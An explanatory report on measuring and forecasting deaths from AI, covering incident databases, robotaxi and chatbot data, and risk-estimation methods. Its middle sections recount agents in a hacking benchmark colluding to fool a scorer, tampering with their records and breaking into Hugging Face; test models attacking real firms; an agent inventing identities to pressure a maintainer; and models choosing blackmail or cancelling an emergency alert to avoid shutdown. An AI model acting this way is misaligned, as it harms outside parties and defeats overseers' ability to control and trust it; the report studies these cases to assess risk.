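Reports to the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that such a rise is hard to interpret because AI may have become more harmful per use, people may be using it more, or journalists may be reporting more of the incidents that occur. Editors' choices also affect the count. One editor, Atherton, noticed fake election videos in Kosovo and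 then searched the local press for earlier cases, so the resulting cluster of entries reflects where he looked.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps a harm must pass through to be entered in an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and then whoever runs the database must find the report and judge it relevant. If 80% of cases passed each step, about a quarter would reach the database. If 50% did, fewer than 2% would. Dramatic harms to English speakers are the most likely to get through. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that another database, AIAAIC, had 424 incidents from the United States and 53 from China. China has about four times as many people, so differences in reporting probably explain much of that gap.

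The harm from a single incident can also be very uncertain. One entry in Atherton's list concerns Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the earthquake that struck Turkey in February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Tens of thousands died, and nobody knows how many a warning would have saved. People who fear careless deployment have this kind of failure in mind, but a count of incidents gives it the same weight as a fake advert.

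Deliberate harm is especially hard to count because attackers don't announce their attempts and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive on whether AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per attempt. If the third view is right, then, most deaths will come from a cause for which records are particularly poor.

### Automated vehicles

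The data on cars are much better, because companies know how far their vehicles have driven. Since 2016, people have died in Tesla cars while the Autopilot driver-assistance system was engaged, according to the HRI Podcast's *Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022). Elaine Herzberg became the first bystander killed by an automated car when an Uber test vehicle hit her in Arizona in March 2018. Federal investigators found that the software had not correctly classified her as a pedestrian and did not brake, the Milwaukee Independent reports. A safety driver was behind the wheel, but having a person nominally in charge did not prevent her death.

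Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three such crashes over the whole distance, where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal safety regulator. The figures count crashes regardless of fault and adjust for the streets the cars use most. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts still see limits in the data, because the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance and the worst crashes are rare. Waymo's figure also combines deaths with serious injuries. American roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so about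 three deaths would be expected if average drivers covered the same distance as Waymo's cars. With so few expected deaths, it would take far more driving to show that the cars save lives, though the reduction in serious crashes makes it likely that they do.

A vehicle can also be involved in a death without causing it. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Someone counting deaths from headlines could blame the robotaxi. But crash rates omit some dangers. Atherton lists a report that a Waymo obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

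Waymo's record is evidence that more machine control doesn't always mean more deaths. It doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues' warning about the fifth level, because a robotaxi performs one narrow task and can't write new software to do another. Waymo's figures also provide no evidence about the safety of driver-assistance systems, which require a person to keep watching the road.

### Chatbots

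Counts of deaths linked to chatbots can mislead badly without a denominator. For 2024, Mengesha and colleagues found two suicides in the AI Incident Database that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. For 2025, their software found between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described large groups, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's list, they found one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

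They then estimated how many risky conversations there had been. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in the United States in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in an estimated 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, even though their share of these conversations fell from 60% to about 33%.

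The estimate counts bad responses, not deaths, and assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. That assumption is doubtful for companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, the group involved in most of the best-known suicides. The total could also rise even as each conversation became safer, so the same year could reasonably be described as alarming or encouraging.

Atherton's list also includes allegations that ChatGPT helped to plan a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and a homicide in Maine in which the attacker's delusional state was reportedly linked to ChatGPT use. The first would be misuse, while the second is closer to careless deployment. In both cases, a person did the killing and might have done it without ChatGPT. Chatbots may also have talked some people out of suicide, but incident databases cannot count those cases.

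### Weapons and older machines

Machines killed people long before modern AI. Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* reports 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In 2007 an automated anti-aircraft gun in South Africa killed nine soldiers, possibly because of a software failure.

The largest death toll that these databases link to AI comes from a war. The AI Incident Database lists a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school on 28 February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated. According to an OECD entry that may describe the same strike, an AI-enabled recognition error reportedly led to more than 160 civilian deaths. Both entries rest on press reports, and software wrote the OECD summary. Neither entry establishes what the system recommended or what the officers who ordered the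 strike knew.

If AI did cause the error, an event well above LEAP's threshold of fifty deaths had already happened when the panel answered in May and June. Whether it was "AI-driven" would depend on how much of the decision people had left to the machine. If the reports are right, the case strongly supports the third view, since the deaths would have resulted from people trusting a faulty system too much, without any misaligned aims.

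### AI agents

Nobody appears to have traced a death to an AI agent in the sense used here. Robotaxis are highly autonomous but are not agents of this kind. In the chatbot cases, people carried out the violence, and the reports on the Iranian strike describe a system that recognised targets.

The agent cases that Atherton lists concern data and money. One agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta safety director who had ordered it to stop. A trading bot transferred $200,000 in digital tokens after a user gave it an instruction in Morse code.

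Artex, a hacking tool built around AI agents, came closer to endangering lives. In November the OECD's monitor linked attacks with such tools to tampering with refrigeration systems, which spoiled food and disrupted blood banks. The monitor's entry mentions no deaths. These attacks are an example of misuse because people directed them, although the agents carried out much of the work.

The lack of any death traced to an agent is only modestly reassuring, because outsiders may be unable to trace one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have the records and system access needed for a diagnosis. If an agent mishandled a hospital's schedule and delayed an operation, the death certificate would probably list the patient's illness as the cause. No one publishes how many hours agents spend on work in which a mistake could kill, so even a true count of zero deaths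 would not give a death rate.

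## What agents did in tests, and how experts read it

No deaths caused by AI agents are known, so specialists judge agents mainly by how they behave in tests. The largest incident so far is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues give mostly the same account of what happened but differ more on why it happened.

### The test behind the July attack

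OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The benchmark gives an agent software with a specified flaw to exploit. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data that the software protects. Under the instructions, agents could use only the specified flaw, and any other route would count as a failure.

To see the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with the safeguards on.

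Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access, and many had impossible tasks. On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks discovered that it could leave notes for the others in an internal store of software packages that they all used, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

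### An attempt to fool a scorer

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the software. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks.

The agents held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not running that check. Much of what the agents did over the next four days, including the attack on another company, was an attempt to get past it.

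The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One with a large remaining computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others specialised, put holds on shared files and vetoed one another's plans, although the system sometimes broke down. Once, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents that were nearly out of budget and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' scores. Some agents also tampered with parts of the records of their own actions, though investigators found only small, obvious trials of this.

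Agents focused on Hugging Face as a possible source of material showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working logins that users had left exposed online, and shared them. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and hundreds dropped other projects to help. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours.

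OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to administrator powers in several of Hugging Face's computer clusters.

The two reports describe the motive differently. OpenAI presents the attack mainly as a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, but 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, so OpenAI's account is incomplete rather than wrong. In their reasoning, 21 mentioned helping the other agents.

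### What the agents refused to do

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe a single agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to take no part in it.

A few others set themselves limits. One avoided using a stolen key to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using its other stolen access. Another asked the group for permission to email a researcher from a hijacked account and request a private dataset. An agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that proposed it complied. Judging by its name, the agent that objected was the one that had found the stolen logins.

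These agents therefore had some limits, but not reliable or sensible ones. Nearly all of them treated breaking into a company as acceptable, while at least one ruled out sending a polite but misleading email. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one.

### How the attack went unnoticed

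OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an earlier ExploitGym run where agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised against stopping the run, saying it wasn't necessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. The responders took the store offline, fixed the weakness they had found and let hacking tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

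Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Most of the leading attackers had already stopped because a large group of runs ended simultaneously early on 12 July. The investigators could not find out why. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. The same delay would be much more serious if the target were a hospital.

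### Other break-ins in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, the access was in fact open. Three models were responsible, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

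- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but it didn't stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
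- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three, which gave Anthropic some hope that more advanced models behave better. Anthropic also warned against drawing strong conclusions from three cases that weren't designed as a comparison. The models had different tasks, and the one that stopped had already broken in.

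The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes something closer to deliberate deception. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

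The maintainer refused approval, so ABC News overstated what happened when it reported that the model had "tricked" humans. But AISI thought that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. The institute had misconfigured some tasks so that they seemed unsolvable by permitted means. That can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

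Much less is public about Meta's case. ABC News reports that a Meta model hacked another company after Meta mistakenly gave the model internet access, and that Meta declined to comment.

### METR's 44 incidents

Agents had also overstepped before the summer, and not only in tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which an agent clearly and knowingly acted against its user's intention, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of models' abilities, and companies supplied two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's reports on its own models. METR believes that most of these 24 happened in real use.

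In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five it took steps that could have fooled the user even if they had looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. The July attack shows that this protection depends on the company doing that monitoring and acting on the alerts.

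The collection can't show how common such behaviour is. METR found more than 100 successful cheats in its own tests and kept the ones it considered most interesting. The large number of cases from Anthropic may also reflect how much the company publishes about its models' faults.

METR gathered the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. METR asked whether agents inside the companies could set up a rogue deployment, one that people neither knew about nor had approved, and whether the agents might try. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

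The July attack doesn't fit METR's definition neatly, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself and knew they were running. But it didn't know that 700 of them had stopped working on their own tasks and were attacking another company together. METR had judged in the spring that agents might hide a small operation. The July attack was large, and it went unnoticed for days even though the agents made little effort to hide it from people.

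### A test in which a person could die

None of these incidents gave an agent a clear choice about whether someone lived. Anthropic had set up such a choice in a 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies, along with a harmless goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. They then told each model that the company was about to replace it, or that the company's new plans conflicted with the model's goal.

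In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%.

In the most extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and dangerous heat. An automatic alert went out to the emergency services, but the model could cancel it. Most of the models were willing to, which would have left the executive to die.

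Anthropic rightly called this setup extremely contrived. The researchers had removed most of the alternatives and placed the threat, the motive and the means close together in a short set of messages. A real agent would rarely face such a clear choice. The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction, though there is some evidence against this. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55% of the time when it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. If it had been playing along, one would expect the opposite. However, a model's stated belief is weak evidence of how it is treating a scenario.

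The models in the study are now old. Anthropic later reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onward no longer blackmailed anyone in this test. This is progress on one kind of failure, but the scenario was famous by then, so newer models may recognise it, and good behaviour there doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Mythos 5, a much later model, invented people to deceive a software maintainer in an attempt to finish a task.

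### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025, a month after *Agentic Misalignment* appeared, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this whole field in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Trainers had reported that chimpanzees appeared to sign in sentences. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that many of its signs copied its teachers or responded to their prompts.

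Summerfield and colleagues thought that researchers studying AI scheming risked making similar mistakes. They objected to relying on striking anecdotes, running experiments without proper controls, and using language that attributes human motives to models. They did not deny that AI systems might scheme, but they wanted better experiments.

The criticism applies well to the test with the trapped executive, because one elaborate story, with few comparisons to show which details mattered, is weak evidence of what agents want. Researchers can reply that safety tests have a more modest purpose. One collapse is enough to show that a bridge can collapse, whereas showing that an ape understands grammar requires ruling out every simpler explanation. This reply works well for studies that show what a model could do, but poorly when people use the same studies to say what models usually do, or why.

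The events of summer 2026 were a better reply, because nobody had designed ExploitGym to tempt agents into attacking a real company. AISI's own position also shifted. In August it wrote that an agent had deceived people as a by-product of pursuing its task, a kind of deception that had until recently been "largely theoretical".

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check in detail how they had classified the agents' motives. Some agents described their actions as "altruistic" or as a "sacrifice", but language models learn to write from human text and may use these words without anything like the human motive. The actions are easier to establish than the motives. An agent did ruin its own run to get information for others, though the best explanation for this is uncertain.

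### Warning, negligence or obedience

Cotra, one of the outside investigators, sees the July attack as a major warning about what more capable agents may do. Other specialists see it mainly as a failure by OpenAI. Misra told Gulf News that "No security engineer would ever let that system run", and Guerrero-Saade called the attack an example of negligence rather than of a super-capable AI going rogue.

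OpenAI's own timeline strongly supports the view that the company was negligent. It gave agents broken tasks, shared credentials and a common store through which they could reach one another. It restarted the tests two days after finding that earlier agents had taken control of that store. An ordinary security team would probably consider the result foreseeable.

Misra also said that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it, and OpenAI largely confirms this. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and later found that some had also learned to use improvised channels, a habit that training then reinforced. Agents shared forbidden material with each other far more as one training run progressed, and OpenAI discovered this only when it looked back. This is a kind of negligence, but it is also very close to Cotra's concern, because a company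 had strengthened a dangerous habit without noticing.

Sundararajan's view, that the models did as instructed and found a hole in the sandbox, fits some incidents much better than others. It fits Anthropic's cases fairly well, because Claude was told to find a flag, given no limits on where to look and falsely assured that nothing around it was real. Anthropic similarly called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, which a careful human tester would not have done.

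The view that agents follow their instructions literally fits the July attack badly. OpenAI's agents broke explicit rules to get a good score. Their instructions ruled out other routes to the flag, and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Sundararajan is right that they did not invent a hostile purpose of their own. They were trying to pass the test, as they had been trained to do.

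Lax security explains how the agents got out, but not why almost all of those on the message board joined the attack. At least one agent in the same environment refused, and Anthropic's research model stopped by itself, so a weak sandbox doesn't force an agent to misbehave, but a strong enough one would have contained the willing agents. People who blame negligence and people who see a warning can therefore agree about what happened in July and still disagree about whether ordinary security, done properly, will contain more capable agents. It is risky to assume that it will, because these agents had already found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

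### Why the tests may exaggerate the danger

Impossible tasks probably did the most to make agents look bad. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with a solvable task has much less reason to look for a way round it. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board, and it had let some of them work far longer than its products allow.

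The agents had also been ordered to hack. Going from breaking into one program to breaking into another is a much smaller step than going from, say, answering a customer's complaint to breaking into a program. The usual safeguards were also off. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its products could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

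OpenAI reported these figures about its own products, but an effect that large is hard to dismiss. It is less clear whether the reduction is large enough. If it applied evenly, about seven of the 700 attackers would remain, and one agent was enough to find the stolen logins.

The order to hack also explains less than it seems to, because agents have resorted to hacking during tasks that had nothing to do with it. OpenAI describes an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet during training in May. It couldn't reach the online files it needed, so it tried to break through the package store to get them. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it on a practice social media site. The site had no setting for the time, so the agent took full control of the computer and changed the time that way.

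However, both tasks were impossible to complete within the rules, and ordinary work includes many tasks like that. A hospital might ask an agent to find a bed for a patient by noon when every bed is taken. The agent would then have a reason to look for a way round the rules, even though nobody had designed the task as a trap.

### What the published accounts may leave out

Other features of the evidence could make the incidents look milder than they were. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as the week after 13 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues answered seven agreed questions, which did not include whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done more serious harm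 in other circumstances. The last question matters most for judging the risk to human lives.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it let them quote only thirty extracts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment, and they said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. But they also acknowledged that some of their decisions about drafting and redactions were affected by a worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

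Using AI to read the transcripts could have distorted the findings in either direction. The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. Such errors would make the agents seem better behaved than they were. The investigators thought the reviewer might also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which would make the attack seem more alarming.

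METR's wider assessment had similar limits. Companies could withdraw without public notice and could remove information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. In its collection of incidents, METR says it can't rule out much more severe cases that companies kept private or never detected.

Anthropic's experience makes undetected cases quite plausible. Its earliest break-ins dated from April, and it found them in late July only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

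## Turning test incidents into forecasts of harm

Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 of its test runs, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test attempts, or about one for every six attempts. The second rate is more than 3,000 times the first, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. The testers set different tasks and counted different things, and neither rate measures the chance that an agent will break into a hospital next year.

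A forecast of deaths needs at least three numbers: how many times people run agents, the chance that a run includes a harmful act, and the chance that such an act kills someone. Multiplying them gives the expected number of fatal incidents. Tests provide evidence mainly about the second number, and only under test conditions.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose hospitals give agents a billion tasks a year, such as ordering drugs, booking scans and assigning beds. A task ends in a death only if five things happen in a row. An event tree shows this sequence as a series of forks. Each fork has a probability that applies once the earlier steps have happened. Every input in this table is invented.

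| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't finish the task within the rules | 0.33% | 1% | 3% |
| It breaks a rule to finish | 0.33% | 1% | 3% |
| The act affects something a patient's life depends on | 0.033% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Nobody catches it in time | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| A patient dies | 0.33% | 1% | 3% |
| **Fatal incidents per year** | **0.0004** | **0.1** | **24** |

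With the middle values, one task in ten billion ends in a death, so a billion tasks a year cause one fatal incident per decade. Nobody has measured these values, and the low and high ones differ from the middle ones by only a factor of three at each step. Yet the low values give one fatal incident every 2,400 years, while the high values give two a month, about 59,000 times as many.

These errors can partly cancel. If each of the five figures is independently as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, all five err in the same direction only once in 16 times. Otherwise, the total is wrong by a factor of three or 27. But a person who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others, so the extreme columns are more common in real arguments than chance would suggest.

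The expected number of deaths also doesn't show how many people a single incident would kill. An average of one death every ten years could mean that one patient dies each decade, or that a network failure kills 50 people every 500 years. A hospital manager and a government minister would prepare quite differently for these two cases.

### What a clean test record can rule out

Statisticians have a quick way to work out how much reassurance to take from tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the true chance of failure in each run is *p* and the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

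(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. After a thousand clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The middle figure for the whole chain in the hospital example is one in ten billion. Testers would need about thirty billion clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below that, which would take about 950 years at one run per second.

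Splitting the chain into steps makes part of the forecast manageable, because a few thousand runs are enough to measure something that happens 1% of the time. A company could find out fairly cheaply how often its agent gets stuck and how often it then breaks a rule. The later steps are harder to measure, because nobody can test an agent on real patients to see how many die.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated, and they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when asked. If a tester catches only half of all failures, a thousand runs with no detected failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%, rather than 0.3%.

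Repeating a test can also change its result, because a language model's answers vary by chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

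Most of those requests had looked safe because failures were rare, but even rare failures happen often when a model handles enough requests. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer. The model will give one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. Most harmful answers don't kill anyone, but the same arithmetic applies to agents' actions.

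### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A small test may show signs of failures that don't occur in it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a bad answer to each test question, even when the model's actual reply was harmless. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added more questions.

The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of questions, fit a straight line through them, and extend the line.

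To illustrate the line with invented numbers, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 180 (an exponent of 2.25), and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 50. A developer could therefore predict bad answers before releasing the model, even if every reply seen in testing had been harmless.

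Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings in their main test, they came that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, so they tend to overestimate the risk.

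They also forecast whether a model would choose options that increased its power, avoided shutdown or copied it elsewhere. These forecasts were more accurate, but they predicted answers to multiple-choice questions. Choosing "copy myself to another server" from two options is very different from doing it, and a model's answers may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

The longest extrapolation in the study was from about 100 questions to about 100,000, but companies' models receive billions. Jones and colleagues think the line could be extended further, but nobody can check a forecast at that scale before release. They also assumed that the questions people ask after release resemble those in the test. This assumption would fail if an attacker changed tactics after each refusal or a company gave the model new tools.

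Researchers made progress on several of these limits in 2026. Jones and colleagues had mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, as an easily computed stand-in for all harmful answers. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid the need for a stand-in. They altered a model so that it misbehaved often, collected its bad answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. With only 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The technique requires access to a model's internals, and they tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

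They also found that small changes in wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving one. The chance was 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". A tester who tried only the first wording would have underestimated the risk from the worst one by a factor of about two million.

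*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly bad response, 10% of prompts like those produce a worse one, and 10% of those produce an extreme one, then the extreme response has a probability of 1 in 1,000. This method reached severe cases with as few as 200 trials. It doesn't require access to a model's internals, so the researchers could study GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the behaviour they measured in these two models was excessively long output, and they constructed their prompts mathematically instead of collecting them from users. They say their results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

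Another approach is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training that moves a model's worst scores closer to the straight line and allows only changes that also lower the risk on the task in question. Engineers in other fields often make a similar trade, such as designing a beam to bend visibly before it breaks.

### Learning from accidents that almost happened

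Reactor meltdowns are also too rare to estimate their frequency from past cases, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies precursors, events that complete part of the sequence leading to an accident without causing one. A review committee recommended this in 1978, and the regulator set up its programme the following summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

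The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method, which in outline has four steps:

1. Reviewers screen the 100 to 200 event reports that get a full review each year and drop about 85% of them.
2. For a serious event, an analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant and enters the failures that actually occurred.
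3. The model calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, damaging the reactor core.
4. If that chance is at least one in a million, the event generally counts as a precursor. At one in a thousand it is a "significant" precursor, and the regulator reports it to Congress.

In February 1996, for example, a transformer fault during a storm cut off outside power to the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina. The emergency generators started, but one failed to connect, and operators took almost two and a half hours to connect it. The analysts estimated that these failures had about a 1 in 500 chance of leading to core damage.

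The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 149 precursors in one decade. The last significant one was in 2002, when inspectors found cracks and damage in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, along with faults that might have disabled emergency cooling. By counting precursors, the regulator can tell whether plants are becoming safer without waiting for a meltdown.

The same reasoning works for agents. In the hospital example, with the middle values, an agent that has already broken a rule has a 1 in a million chance of causing a death. If nobody has noticed the act in time, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000. Both probabilities would meet the nuclear threshold. The July attack went unnoticed for about a week, so an analyst would treat the first two steps and the failure to notice as having happened, then estimate the probability of the remaining steps.

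But the nuclear analysts have a detailed model of each plant and its safety systems, and they send their results to the plant's owner for a 30-day review. Nobody appears to have a comparable model of how an agent, a company's network and a hospital ward interact, so the remaining probabilities would still be guesses. The July attack also occurred with safeguards switched off, so an analyst would need to work out which of those failures could have happened with them on.

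METR has taken a step in this direction by collecting 44 incidents and grading each by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, from routine security to an active human investigation. It also marks the incidents that came close to what a minimal rogue deployment would require. The resulting ranking of near misses by severity is useful for spotting trends, but the grades aren't probabilities, so they can't be multiplied to produce a forecast.

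### Mapping every path in advance

Precursor analysis starts with an event that has happened, whereas probabilistic risk assessment starts by listing everything that could go wrong and estimating how likely and how serious each possibility is. NASA used probabilistic risk assessment in the Apollo programme, and the nuclear and chemical industries adopted it too. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators.

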